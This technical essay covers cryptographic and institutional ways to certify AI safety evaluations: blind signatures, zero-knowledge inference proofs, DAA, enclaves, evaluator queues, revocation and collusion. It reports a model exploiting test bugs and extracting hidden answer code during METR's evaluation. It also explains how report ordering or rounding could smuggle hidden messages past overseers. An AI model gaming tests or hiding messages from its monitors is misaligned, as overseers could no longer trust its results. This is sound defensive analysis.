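Most verifiers want a certificate that identifies the model, because they need to know that it covers the one they are using. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, complains that outsiders have no way to confirm that the system they use is the one that was evaluated. An anonymous certificate would make this harder to confirm.

There are also too few frontier developers to hide among. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four. If a verifier knew that a certificate belonged to one of those four, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. The verifier could usually do better by looking at the model's price, its speed or the style of its answers.

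An anonymous certificate could still be useful in a few situations. A government department might want to compare bids without knowing who the bidders are, but still require every model to have passed a safety test. A bank might want to show that its chatbot runs on an evaluated model without telling attackers which one, although attackers could often identify the model by talking to it.

Blind signatures are a better fit for AI agents that visit websites on people's behalf. A website might refuse agents whose models had not passed a test for misuse. If every agent had to present a certificate with its own permanent key, websites could track the agent's owner from one site to the next, as they could have done with endorsement keys. With blind signatures, an agent could hide among all the agents in use, while a company that trains models could hide only among the handful of others that do.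 Blind signatures already do much the same job for web browsers and phones.

### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass lets visitors prove something about themselves to a website, such as that they are probably human, without revealing who they are. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) describes four roles. The client is the visitor's device. The attester checks the device or its owner, perhaps through an account or a puzzle. The issuer signs tokens, and the website accepts them.

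In a typical exchange, the website asks the client for a token from an issuer it trusts. The client passes the attester's check and sends the issuer a blinded request. The issuer signs it, the client removes the blinding, and the website checks the token and lets the client in. Each token works once. Checking some types of token requires the issuer's secret key, while checking others, including those that use RSA blind signatures, requires only the public key.

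Blind signatures are widely used. According to the reference site sysdesign-wiki, Apple's iCloud Private Relay, which hides users' IP addresses from websites, uses billions of tokens a day.

Blinding prevents the attester, issuer and website from matching a token to the request that produced it from the token itself, even if they pool all their records. But they can sometimes identify the visitor from timing or internet addresses. For example, if the attester's log shows that one phone asked for a token at 14:03:07, a website received a token at 14:03:08, and no other phone asked at about that time, the two logs together identify the visitor.

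How much this matters depends on which roles share an operator. Davidson and colleagues assume that roles under one operator can collude and that separate operators don't.

| Who runs the roles | What privacy then depends on |
|---|---|
| One organisation runs all three | The check must not identify the client, and clients must get and spend tokens at different times or through a service that hides their address |
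| One runs the attester and issuer | The same gap in time or route, and the issuer must not learn which website the token is for |
| One runs the issuer and website | The attester must not share what it knows, and the issuer must serve more than one website |
| Three separate organisations | None of the three may share records, and tokens should not reveal to the attester which website a client is visiting |

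Davidson and colleagues' design does not cover how to prevent collusion. Clients also have to trust the attester not to disclose information about them, though they can treat issuers and websites as hostile. The attester therefore takes over part of the Privacy CA's role as the party that knows who a client is, but it never sees the finished token.

An evaluator could fit naturally into this system. An agent's enclave would prove which model it was running, and an attester would look up the model's hash in the evaluator's list of models that had passed. The issuer would then sign a blinded token. This process is much closer to the Privacy CA's work than an evaluation is, because the evaluator has already made the hard judgement and the attester only has to look up the result.

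Davidson and colleagues give two warnings that would apply here. The first is that a token's privacy depends on how many clients could have presented it. They contrast a group of two with a group of 2³², or about 4 billion. Each bit of extra information in a token can halve the group, so two bits are enough to identify one of four developers, but identifying one of 4 billion agents takes 32. The second warning is that the choice of signing key also counts as extra information. An evaluator that used a different key for each developer could tell which developer held each certificate, despite the blinding. Developers would need a way to check that they were all getting the same key.

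The other warning is that if an issuer relies on several attesters and someone compromises one of them, websites can't tell which tokens came through the bad one, so they have to distrust every token from that issuer. Suppose one issuer signed anonymous certificates on behalf of five evaluators, and one evaluator turned out to have taken bribes. The certificates from the four honest evaluators would become worthless too. Naming the evaluator in each certificate would prevent this, but each certificate holder would then be hidden among fewer others.

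### Partially blind and predicate blind signatures

Partially blind signatures make this sort of compromise possible. *Fair anonymity for the Tor network* (2014) explains that the signer sees the common part of the message in full but learns nothing about the blinded part. An evaluator could put the test's name, version and an expiry date in the common part and the developer's new key in the blinded part. The expiry date would address the anonymous contributor's 2002 concern about old certificates.

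The evaluator has to fix the test and its pass mark before signing, because the common part can only refer to them. "Passed version 3 of the hacking test" is useful to a verifier only if version 3 means the same thing for every model. A finding that the evaluator wrote specially for one model would also identify that model.

Other variants change who can trace or produce a signature. With fair blind signatures, a designated authority can link a signature to the signing session that produced it. This would make it possible to trace a bad certificate, but it would also bring back a party that can identify people. *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (2025) describes threshold blind signatures, which several signers must cooperate to produce. If three of five evaluators had to take part, a thief who stole one evaluator's key couldn't create false certificates with that key alone.

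Fuchsbauer and Wolf (2023), in *(Concurrently Secure) Blind Schnorr Signatures*, developed a more general version called predicate blind signatures. The signer sets a condition, or predicate, that the hidden message must meet, and signs only if the customer supplies a valid zero-knowledge proof that the message meets it. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their method produces Schnorr signatures, a type that Bitcoin uses. It also stays secure when many customers request signatures at the same time, while the earlier method for blindly signing Schnorr signatures had been broken by such simultaneous requests.

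For example, an evaluator could require the developer to prove that the hidden message contains the hash of a model on the evaluator's list of passes. The evaluator would sign without learning which model the developer had picked, but would know that the model hadn't failed. This answers the objection to signing blind, because the evaluator has already examined every model on the list and the proof shows that the signature covers one of them. The evaluator has to write the condition as an exact computation beforehand, because a developer can't prove that a model meets an undefined standard.

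In principle, the condition could also require that the hidden model score at least 90% on a certain test. The proof would then show what the evaluator is supposed to check, and the signature would add little.

### Proving a score without showing the model

Researchers have been working on proofs of that kind. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them, and then proves that the committed model achieved a certain score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposed publishing benchmark results with such a proof. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without further contact with the prover.) The developer could later attach a proof to an individual answer, so that users could confirm it came from the model with the published score. This gives verifiers the connection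 that Tang finds missing, while the weights stay secret.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, set out a protocol for an evaluator and a developer:

1. The evaluator fixes the scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer turns the rule and the model's architecture into a fixed computation, and commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the evaluator choose the test questions and send them.
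4. The developer runs the model on the questions and proves the score.
5. The evaluator checks the proof and whether the score is in range.

The order stops the developer from training for the test, because it can't change the weights after committing to them without invalidating the proof. So the scoring method has to come before the commitment and the questions after it.

The scoring rule also has to be arithmetic. The rules Liang and colleagues describe include measures of how well a model predicts a text, whether it does so equally well for two groups of people, and what probability it assigns to a refusal after a dangerous request. A rule that depends on a human expert reading the answers won't work, because the expert's judgement isn't part of the computation. A proof could probably cover a probe, since a probe does more arithmetic on the activations. But somebody would first have to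 design and test the probe on the model, which takes the kind of access the proof was meant to avoid.

This protocol would still reveal the model's architecture and the test questions. The architecture is public because the evaluator has to know what computation it is checking. The weights stay hidden, but a developer that considers its architecture valuable might refuse to take part. The developer also sees the test questions. This doesn't harm the current test, but the evaluator can't safely reuse them on the next model. In Google's double-blind pilot, by contrast, the enclave kept the questions hidden from the developer.

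A developer could also commit to ten versions of a model and show the public only the one that passed. The evaluator chose the questions each time, so it would know about the other nine and should publish the number of attempts with the result.

### What the proofs cost

Until recently these proofs were too slow for models that people use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested another system, DeepProve, on the old GPT-2 models. The largest took 526 seconds to process 16 tokens, about a dozen words, on an ordinary processor.

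Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic announced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). FlashProve is meant to let users check that a reply came from the model they asked for, not from a cheaper one that a middleman substituted. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a rival system and compared the two.

| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time |
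|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run | 388 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 131 seconds for the main operations |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 |

The hardware varied, so the times are only roughly comparable. FlashProve's model also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it takes less compute to run and to prove than you would expect from its size.

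Sable's proof cost 6.4 cents in rented computing power. At that rate, an evaluator could get proofs for 1,000 test questions of 4,096 tokens each for

1,000 × $0.064 = $64

and it would take about 26 hours on one graphics chip. That is trivial next to the cost of an evaluator's staff. It's harder to justify for everyday use. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a proof multiplies the cost of running the model by 70 to 95. An enclave adds a few per cent when nobody is measuring activations. A developer might therefore prove every answer in an evaluation and only a random sample of the answers it gives to customers.

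Sable isn't suitable for secret models, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights. An evaluator that asked 1,000 questions a day, with a separate proof for each, would reach that number in under three weeks. Solberg intends the current version for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only one token, the one the model gives the highest probability of coming next. This would be enough for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter. For longer replies, an optional setting checks every token against a looser standard. Unlike Sable, FlashProve doesn't check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that makes a model's replies vary.

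Both systems produce proofs about a slightly different model from the one developers normally run. Language models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware, while the proofs need exact whole numbers. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version disagreed with the original on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. But a certificate would strictly apply only to the whole-number version. A developer could still serve the original, which could behave differently on rare prompts, and those are often the ones that matter for safety.

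Checking only part of the computation takes less computing power. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate values in a few milliseconds, then reveals the values along one path through the network. Because it also reveals the weights on that path, a developer that wants to keep its model secret would have to limit the number of checks.

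The choice between a proof and an enclave depends mostly on which secrets matter more. A proof doesn't require anyone to trust a processor's maker, and outsiders can check it years later, but the developer learns the questions. An evaluator whose questions took months to write, such as a set on biological weapons, would do better with an enclave. An evaluator that can easily generate new questions could use a proof if the developer is willing to reveal the model's architecture.

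## Keeping evaluation and its certificates available

The Privacy CA had to be online at all hours, but each request took only a moment, so an operator could meet extra demand by buying servers. Verifiers may want to check an AI evaluator's certificate at any time, perhaps years after the evaluation. But the evaluation itself takes several weeks of skilled work, which more servers won't supply.

Cryptographers largely solved the first problem for security chips in 2004, and much of their solution applies to AI evaluators. The second problem is harder and depends on staff, money and contracts.

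### How DAA took the authority offline

The industry's alternative to the Privacy CA was Direct Anonymous Attestation. Brickell, Camenisch and Chen proved it secure under stated assumptions in *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (2004). A TPM gets a signature from an issuer once. It can then prove to any number of verifiers that it has the signature, without revealing it or contacting the issuer again.

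The issuer's public key includes four numbers, n, R, S and Z. Camenisch describes how a TPM joins the scheme, which in simplified form goes like this:

1. The TPM picks a secret number f and a random number w. It sends the issuer U = Rᶠ·Sʷ mod n, in which w hides f.
2. It also sends a pseudonym computed from f and the issuer's name, and proves in zero knowledge that it formed both numbers correctly.
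3. The issuer checks that the chip is genuine and compares the pseudonym with earlier ones from the same chip, so that one chip can't collect many credentials.
4. The issuer picks a prime e and a random number u, finds the number A for which Aᵉ·U·Sᵘ = Z mod n, and returns A, e and u. Finding A should be impractical for anyone who doesn't know the prime factors of n.
5. The TPM adds w and u to get v. It now has a signature on f, because Aᵉ·Rᶠ·Sᵛ = Z mod n.

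The issuer has signed f without seeing it. When the TPM later needs to attest to a verifier, it signs as follows:

1. The TPM and the verifier settle on a number ζ (the Greek letter zeta).
2. The TPM computes N = ζᶠ, again as a remainder after division by a large public number, and sends N to the verifier.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows values of A, e, f and v that fit the issuer's equation, and that N contains the same f. The proof also serves as a signature on a new attestation identity key.
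4. The verifier checks the proof. It then raises ζ to the power of every f that is known to have leaked, and rejects the TPM if any result equals N.

A small example shows how a chip can prove that it holds f without revealing it. Suppose all results are remainders after division by 23, ζ is 2 and f is 7. Then N is 13, because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. The chip picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 3. The chip computes 4 − 3 × 7 = −17. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so the chip sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 5. The verifier computes 2⁵ × 13³, gets 16, and accepts because this matches the first number the chip sent.

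An impostor could prepare an answer to one challenge but would have to guess which challenge it would get. Camenisch suggests settings that give it a 1 in 2⁸⁰ chance of success. In the full scheme the chip derives the challenge from a hash, so it can produce the proof without waiting for a reply.

The list of leaked keys doesn't need an authority either. Anyone who finds a stolen f, along with its A, e and v, can publish them, and everyone else can check that the values satisfy the issuer's equation.

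### What the choice of ζ costs

If a chip uses the same ζ twice, it produces the same N twice. In the example, every visit with ζ = 2 gives N = 13, while a verifier that used ζ = 3 would see N = 2. The choice of ζ therefore determines who can link a user's visits and which cheats a verifier can catch.

| How ζ is chosen | Who can link a user's visits | Which stolen keys a verifier can catch |
|---|---|---|
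| At random each time | Nobody | Those already published |
| From the verifier's name and the date | That verifier, within one day | Also those used suspiciously often that day |
| From the verifier's name | That verifier, indefinitely | Also those used suspiciously often with that verifier |
| The same for everyone | All verifiers, by comparing N | Also those used suspiciously often anywhere |

The Trusted Computing Group proposed deriving ζ from the verifier's name. With ζ fixed in this way, a website could link a user's visits without anyone's help. Camenisch therefore thought that DAA gave users less privacy than the Privacy CA, which issued a new certificate for each visit. The one-time certificates he proposed would have prevented this linking, but they needed a party online to issue them.

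### Intel's retired service

*One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, reports that DAA had been implemented in millions of chips and that Intel had put a related scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), into its processors. The paper also proposes fixes for serious flaws that other researchers had pointed out in the version for newer TPMs. One flaw could reduce the strength of a key from 128 bits to 85. Another let an attacker who took over a computer identify its past attestations. An earlier attempt to repair a third flaw would have let a sabotaged chip hide identifying information in its signatures.

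Hardware support did not lead to wide use. When Intel designed SGX, its enclave technology, it noticed a lack of services that used TPMs for general attestation, according to its paper *An update on 3rd Party Attestation*, so it set up its own free service based on EPID.

This brought back the online authority that DAA had removed. A verifier sent each attestation to Intel, whose servers checked that it came from a member of a valid group of processors. Intel later listed the drawbacks. Some customers couldn't reach the internet from the machines concerned, some didn't want to leave decisions about trust to another company, and some had distributed systems that worked better without a single point of verification. Others had requirements that conflicted with EPID's privacy protections.

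By 2022 Intel had dropped EPID from its newer large server processors, mainly because data-centre customers wanted more control and less reliance on Intel's infrastructure. Intel's *End of Life Announcement* gave the remaining users notice to move, and Intel shut the service down on 2 April 2025. Intel explained that many of the products involved were no longer supported and that newer ones worked only with the replacement.

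The replacement lets a data centre download a certificate for each of its machines, along with lists of revoked certificates, and check attestations using its own copies. In *Formal Foundations for Intel SGX Data Center Attestation Primitives*, Sardar, Faqeh and Fetzer (2020) credited it with addressing availability concerns and improving performance. But the copies expire, so customers still depend on Intel for new ones. On Intel's forum, a customer named Kimura asked whether the company would replace a signing certificate before it expired on 21 May 2025. A moderator replied that Intel had issued a new one that day.

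Intel's data-centre customers mostly wanted to check attestations without contacting Intel, and cared less about hiding their machines' identities. Verifiers of AI models similarly have less use for anonymity, since they usually need to know which model a certificate covers. An evaluator can therefore copy DAA's offline checking and leave out most of its cryptography for anonymity.

### Attestable Audits

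If an evaluation certificate is just a signed statement of the model's hash and the result, anyone with the evaluator's public key can check it without contacting the evaluator. The certificate therefore remains usable when the evaluator is temporarily unavailable or has gone out of business. An evaluator that signs a few dozen certificates a year can also keep its signing key offline, which the Privacy CA could not do.

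However, a customer who uses a model over the internet can't hash its weights, so they can't tell whether the certificate applies to it. *Attestable Audits*, published in June 2025 by four researchers at the University of Cambridge, addresses this with three steps, each run in an enclave.

1. **Prepare the model.** This step is optional. The developer loads an encrypted model, and the enclave compresses it by storing each weight in fewer bits. The enclave then signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
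2. **Run the audit.** The evaluator and a regulator have already agreed on the test code and questions. The evaluator loads these in encrypted form, the developer loads the model, and the enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. It signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public registry.
3. **Serve the model.** A new enclave fetches the statements from the registry and refuses to run any model whose hash doesn't match. A user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back the reply with a signed statement that links the prompt, the reply, the model and its audit result.

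The evaluator takes no part in the third step. The enclave needs the registry when it starts, but anyone can keep a copy of a public registry, so the enclave doesn't have to depend on a single server. Users can also keep the signed replies as evidence. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car whose operator has to prove in court after an accident that the software in control had passed its audit.

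The design was tested on a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The enclave could use only an ordinary processor, which made it slow and expensive.

| Set-up | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
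| Graphics chip, less compressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the same cores without it, and about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper gives the second ratio as 21.7, but that is the ratio for the processor without an enclave ($2.61 ÷ $0.12). At 1.84 tokens a second, a 300-token reply takes 2 minutes and 43 seconds, which few customers would accept.

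These overhead figures are now out of date. The researchers expected graphics chips with enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and in the 2026 tests on much larger models, such enclaves added only a few per cent of overhead when nobody was measuring activations.

Even with faster chips, the enclave in the first step can prove only that a compressed model came from a certain original, not that the two behave alike. In the test, the compressed model scored about 7 points lower than the one on the graphics chip, partly because of the compression. A developer that serves the original should therefore have the original audited. Everyone also has to trust the enclave's maker. The parties could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware and let each verifier choose which maker to trust, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model or the questions.

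### How long evaluators get with a model

None of this helps if the evaluator has no time. The 20 business days in the European code of practice are well above what evaluators usually report. Charnock and colleagues found that in 2025 outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Sonnet 4.5. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 for ten business days each, which is an improvement but still half the European figure.

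A short evaluation limits what evaluators can try. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build tools for a particular model or repeat tests that failed. METR used five tasks on Opus 5.5 and described its evaluation as preliminary.

Evaluators can also run out of tests that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. It couldn't, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to find one by testing alone. Evaluators have to do that work between evaluations, when they may have no one paying for it.

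Later that month, METR's (2026) software tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a result that depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When a model cheats, staff have to decide which of its successes count, so a seemingly automatic test can still take a lot of their time.

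The work also arrives in bunches. METR published summaries on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, on 1 and 22 September, and its observations on a third, Mythos 5.2, date from 23 September. Its deeper study of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time. There are few highly experienced evaluators, and every developer wants them just before a release.

Some of the delay comes before any testing, in the legal agreements and code review that Trask and colleagues named as the main bottleneck. Enclaves also add a scheduling problem because, as Charnock and colleagues note, the existing tools need all the parties online at once. Standard contracts and a liaison officer at the developer would shorten this stage without making the evaluation less thorough.

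### Why a nearly full evaluator is a slow one

Hurel and colleagues count 30 models in two years at Britain's AI Security Institute, or 15 a year. A busier evaluator might appear to have enough staff and still keep developers waiting for months.

Suppose an evaluator has three teams, each takes an average of three weeks per model, and the year has 48 working weeks. Together the teams can finish one model a week, or 48 a year. If requests arrive at random and the length of each job varies widely, the standard formula for such a queue (known as M/M/3) gives the average wait before work starts:

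wait = chance that all teams are busy ÷ spare capacity per week

With 40 models a year, all three teams are busy 70% of the time and the spare capacity is 1 − 40/48, or one-sixth of a model a week. The average wait is 0.70 ÷ (1/6), or about 4 weeks. With 46 models a year, all three teams are busy 92% of the time and the spare capacity is 1/24 of a model a week. The average wait is 0.92 ÷ (1/24), or about 22 weeks, so a 15% increase in demand makes the wait about five times as long.

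With 46 models a year to evaluate, adding a fourth team would cut the wait to a little over one week. But each team would have no model to work on 28% of the time, which a funder might see as waste. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even a basic evaluation costs $300,000 to $600,000. At the lower figure, a fourth team that completed 16 evaluations a year would cost about $4.8 million a year. It could use its free weeks to write the harder tests that METR lacked.

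The formula is only a guide. Evaluations probably vary less in length than it assumes, which would shorten the wait, but developers tend to release models at about the same time, which would lengthen it. The 22-week figure is also a long-run average, and the backlog would take years to build up fully. An evaluator should therefore watch how busy its teams are, because it may already have a long queue by the time developers complain.

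Evaluators can also save time by not repeating the same work for every model. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters such as a company's governance and security once or twice a year, and using faster checks for new releases. METR already divides its work roughly this way, with quick tests of individual models and a longer study of Anthropic.

### Expiry and withdrawal

A certificate can go out of date soon after the evaluator signs it. METR (2026) published its summary on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but the observations in it were 47 days old and came from an early snapshot of the model. METR had since learned much more from its study inside Anthropic, and it referred readers to that study. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during 20 business days of testing that the results no longer describe the version customers receive.

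Including the model's hash solves part of this, since the old certificate won't match a retrained model. But a developer can change a model's behaviour without touching its weights, for example by removing a filter or giving the model new tools. The evaluator may also learn something new about an unchanged model, for example that it cheated on the test.

Brundage and colleagues write that findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to state the conditions it rests on, including the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If one of these changes materially, the certificate should be flagged or downgraded until somebody has reviewed it. They admit that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should count. A designer could start with rules like these:

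| Event | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| New weights, even after brief retraining | Ends at once; the evaluator decides whether a shorter test is enough for a new one |
| New filter, tool or standing instructions | Suspended until an agreed set of automated tests has passed |
| Serious incident, or a new way round the safeguards | Evaluator reviews it within a fixed number of days |
| None of these | Expires on a stated date, such as six months after the test |

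The developer usually knows about a change first, so the contract should require it to tell the evaluator beforehand. Automated monitoring can catch some of the changes the developer fails to report.

To tell verifiers about withdrawals, the evaluator can publish a signed list of withdrawn certificates, which they download and keep, much as Intel's customers now do. If verifiers instead asked the evaluator before each use, it would need to be online at all times, like the Privacy CA. The list needs its own expiry date. If verifiers accept a list for seven days, they can keep working through an outage of up to a week, but they may also rely on a withdrawn certificate for that long. A list for certificates about help with biological weapons might need to expire after one day, while a month might be fine for certificates about factual accuracy.

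Signing a new list every day would mean using a key often, so the evaluator should have a separate key that can withdraw certificates but can't issue them. Someone who stole this key could cause disruption but couldn't certify a dangerous model. If someone stole the main key instead, the dates in a public registry would let verifiers reject only the certificates registered after the theft.

### Withdrawing an anonymous certificate

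To withdraw a named certificate, the evaluator puts the model's hash on the revocation list. If it used a blind signature, it knows which model has turned out to be dangerous but not which certificate belongs to that model. People on the 2002 mailing list found the same problem with a blinded Privacy CA.

DAA's leaked-key check works only after somebody has published the secret. Camenisch and colleagues describe a method that EPID added for secrets that stay hidden. Every signature contains a random number B and B raised to the power of the signer's secret. To revoke a misbehaving chip, the authority lists one of its signatures. Every chip must then prove in zero knowledge, each time it signs, that its secret did not produce any signature on the list. The revoked chip can't do this, and nobody learns which chip it was.

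A list with 1,000 entries requires an honest chip to produce 1,000 extra proofs for each signature. The method also needs a suspicious signature to start from, but an AI evaluator usually starts with a suspicious model and has nothing to put on the list unless somebody catches that model presenting its certificate.

The evaluator could instead withdraw the key it used for every certificate of that type. With four developers, the three honest ones would have to replace their certificates, which is inconvenient but possible. With millions of AI agents, withdrawing the key would be very disruptive, so their certificates should last only hours or days. The evaluator could then remove the model from its list of passes, refuse new certificates to agents that run it, and wait for the old ones to expire.

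### When the evaluator is late

If an evaluation isn't finished by the planned release date, the developer can wait, release the model provisionally, or go to another evaluator.

Delaying a model's release protects the public most when a mistake would be hard to undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so a later finding that the model is dangerous would come too late. The same applies to the first model that might have some catastrophic ability. But a developer that waited 22 weeks could lose much of its lead over its rivals, and few would wait voluntarily. Delaying public release also doesn't reduce the risks from a model that the company's own staff already use.

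A provisional release suits a modest update to a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict or withdraw it. The registry should list the model as "evaluation in progress" and give a deadline, and the developer might admit only approved customers until then. Everyone may get used to the provisional status, so access should narrow automatically if the deadline passes without a result, without anyone having to make that unpopular decision.

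Another evaluator can help if it is already prepared. An unprepared one would have to negotiate contracts, get its staff approved and learn the developer's systems, which could take longer than waiting for the first evaluator. It would also be one more organisation that knows the developer's secrets. The parties should therefore name a reserve evaluator in advance and have it sign the same terms and use the same published test. If the developer could choose the substitute at the last minute, it might pick a lenient one.

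The contract also needs to say when the evaluator's time starts. Otherwise, a developer could hand over a working model two weeks late, blame the evaluator for missing the deadline and claim the right to a provisional release. The time should start on the day the evaluator confirms that it has all the promised access, and pause whenever that access fails.

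## Preventing collusion

An evaluator with enough time, staff and access can still do harm if it secretly works with one of the parties it is supposed to keep apart. The main worry with the Privacy CA was that it would work with a website to unmask a user. AI evaluation involves more parties, and some of them could gain from a false result as well as from a leaked secret.

### Who might collude

| Pair | What each would gain | How it might show |
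|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and regulator | The regulator sees secrets it has no right to demand; the evaluator gets official work or lenient supervision | The regulator's questions to the developer mention confidential details |
| Evaluator and rival developer | The rival gets a training method; the evaluator's staff get money or jobs | A staff member joins the rival, or the rival suddenly makes similar progress |
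| Evaluator and the developer it assesses | The developer gets a pass it didn't earn; the evaluator keeps its fee and its access | Another evaluator repeats the test and gets a different result, or the model causes an accident |
| Cloud provider and chip maker | Both get the weights or the test questions, or can sell a forged result | Possibly nothing, because a forged attestation can look like a real one |

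The danger is that an evaluator shares information with a regulator informally, for instance when an official who controls the evaluator's licence asks for a quick look at something outside the agreed terms. A developer that suspected such sharing would probably give the next evaluator less access. Giving a regulator the full report under a law or a contract is not collusion.

Collusion between an evaluator and the developer it assesses produces a false certificate. Encryption, secure rooms and blind signatures don't prevent this, because the collusion doesn't leak any secrets. They can make it harder to catch, because fewer outsiders see the evidence. An enclave can stop the evaluator from changing a score after the test, since the hardware signs the result, but the two parties could still choose a test that the model is sure to pass.

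An evaluator and a developer can collude without an explicit deal. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need good relations with developers to get access to future models, and may feel pressure to avoid findings that would risk that access. An evaluator's director might, for example, soften a paragraph of a report without being asked.

### How DAA's issuer could still track users

DAA was supposed to make it safe for the issuer and the verifier to pool their records. In 2007, however, a researcher named Rudolph noticed that a dishonest issuer could track users without breaking any of the cryptography. Leung, Chen and Mitchell (2007), in *On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, examined how realistic this was. (Chen had helped to design DAA.)

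A DAA issuer has a long-term key, which an outside authority certifies. It also has shorter-term keys, which it certifies itself and uses to issue credentials. A verifier has to know which shorter-term key the issuer used, or it can't check the chip's proof. An honest issuer uses the same key for a very large number of chips, but a dishonest one could do the following:

1. The issuer makes a new shorter-term key for each chip and records it next to the chip's endorsement key.
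2. The chip later proves to a website that it has a credential, and passes on the issuer's certificate for that key.
3. The website tells the issuer which key it saw.
4. The issuer looks up the key in its records and identifies the chip.

Leung and colleagues replied that an issuer would struggle to hide it if it tracked everyone by giving each customer a different key. Making each key takes at least 160 large exponentiations and possibly six times as many. If websites get the keys from a public directory, anyone can see that the issuer has far too many, and a website might have to try hundreds of thousands of keys to check one proof. If the chip supplies the key, an honest website that keeps a log will soon notice that one issuer seems to have a different key for every customer.

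Tracking one person is much easier to hide than tracking everyone, because the issuer needs only two keys, one for the target and one for everybody else. The target can't tell from the credential that their key is different. Users could compare keys, but this works much better against mass tracking. If an issuer singles out one of its 1,000 users and 50 of them compare keys, there is only a 5% chance that the target is among the 50. If the issuer had given every user a different key, any two who compared would have noticed.

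Leung and colleagues also considered several remedies. An outside authority could certify both kinds of key, but users would have to trust it not to certify too many. Another option, considered a few years after DAA had removed the Privacy CA, was to add a new third party to watch the issuer. It would count how many chips had credentials under each key, so that users could avoid an issuer whose key they shared with only three others. The chips would have to show this third party their endorsement keys or send it anonymous proofs, which a dishonest issuer could fake to inflate the count. Leung and colleagues concluded that a perfect solution was still an open problem.

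Rudolph's method exploits the way issuers manage their keys. *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2015) described a flaw in the original DAA protocol itself and proposed a fix. Corrupt issuers and verifiers could also exploit this flaw. Cryptographers had published a security proof for the protocol, and the TPM standard of the time required chips to support it.

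### Hidden messages in an evaluation report

An evaluator's report could carry hidden information in a similar way. The issuer's choice of key was supposed to mean nothing, and neither should the order in which a report lists its tests. But 20 test results can appear in

20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸

different orders, so the choice of order can carry about 61 bits. A rival would need only 36 bits to learn how many layers a model has (10 bits, for up to 1,024 layers), how wide they are (16 bits, for a width of up to 65,536) and how many experts it has (another 10 bits). The last digits of the scores or the choice between two synonyms could carry more.

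Users can expose Rudolph's trick by comparing keys because an honest issuer gives everyone the same one. This check doesn't work for evaluation reports, which are supposed to differ from one model to the next. The better defence is to leave the evaluator few choices. The contract could require it to list the tests alphabetically, round scores to the nearest per cent and publish on a fixed day. A separate editor could reword the remaining text, but might introduce mistakes and would be one more person to trust.

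These precautions matter most when software in an enclave writes the report, because the report may be the only way a corrupted program can get a message out. They do less to stop a human evaluator who wants to help a rival, since that person can phone the rival directly.

### Does it take two to break an enclave?

Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider and a chip maker would have to collude to see inside an enclave or fake its computation. The chip encrypts its memory with keys that the cloud provider can't read, and the chip maker, which vouches for the chip, doesn't have the machine. Someone who thinks these two companies have too little reason to collude can therefore be very confident that their data is safe.

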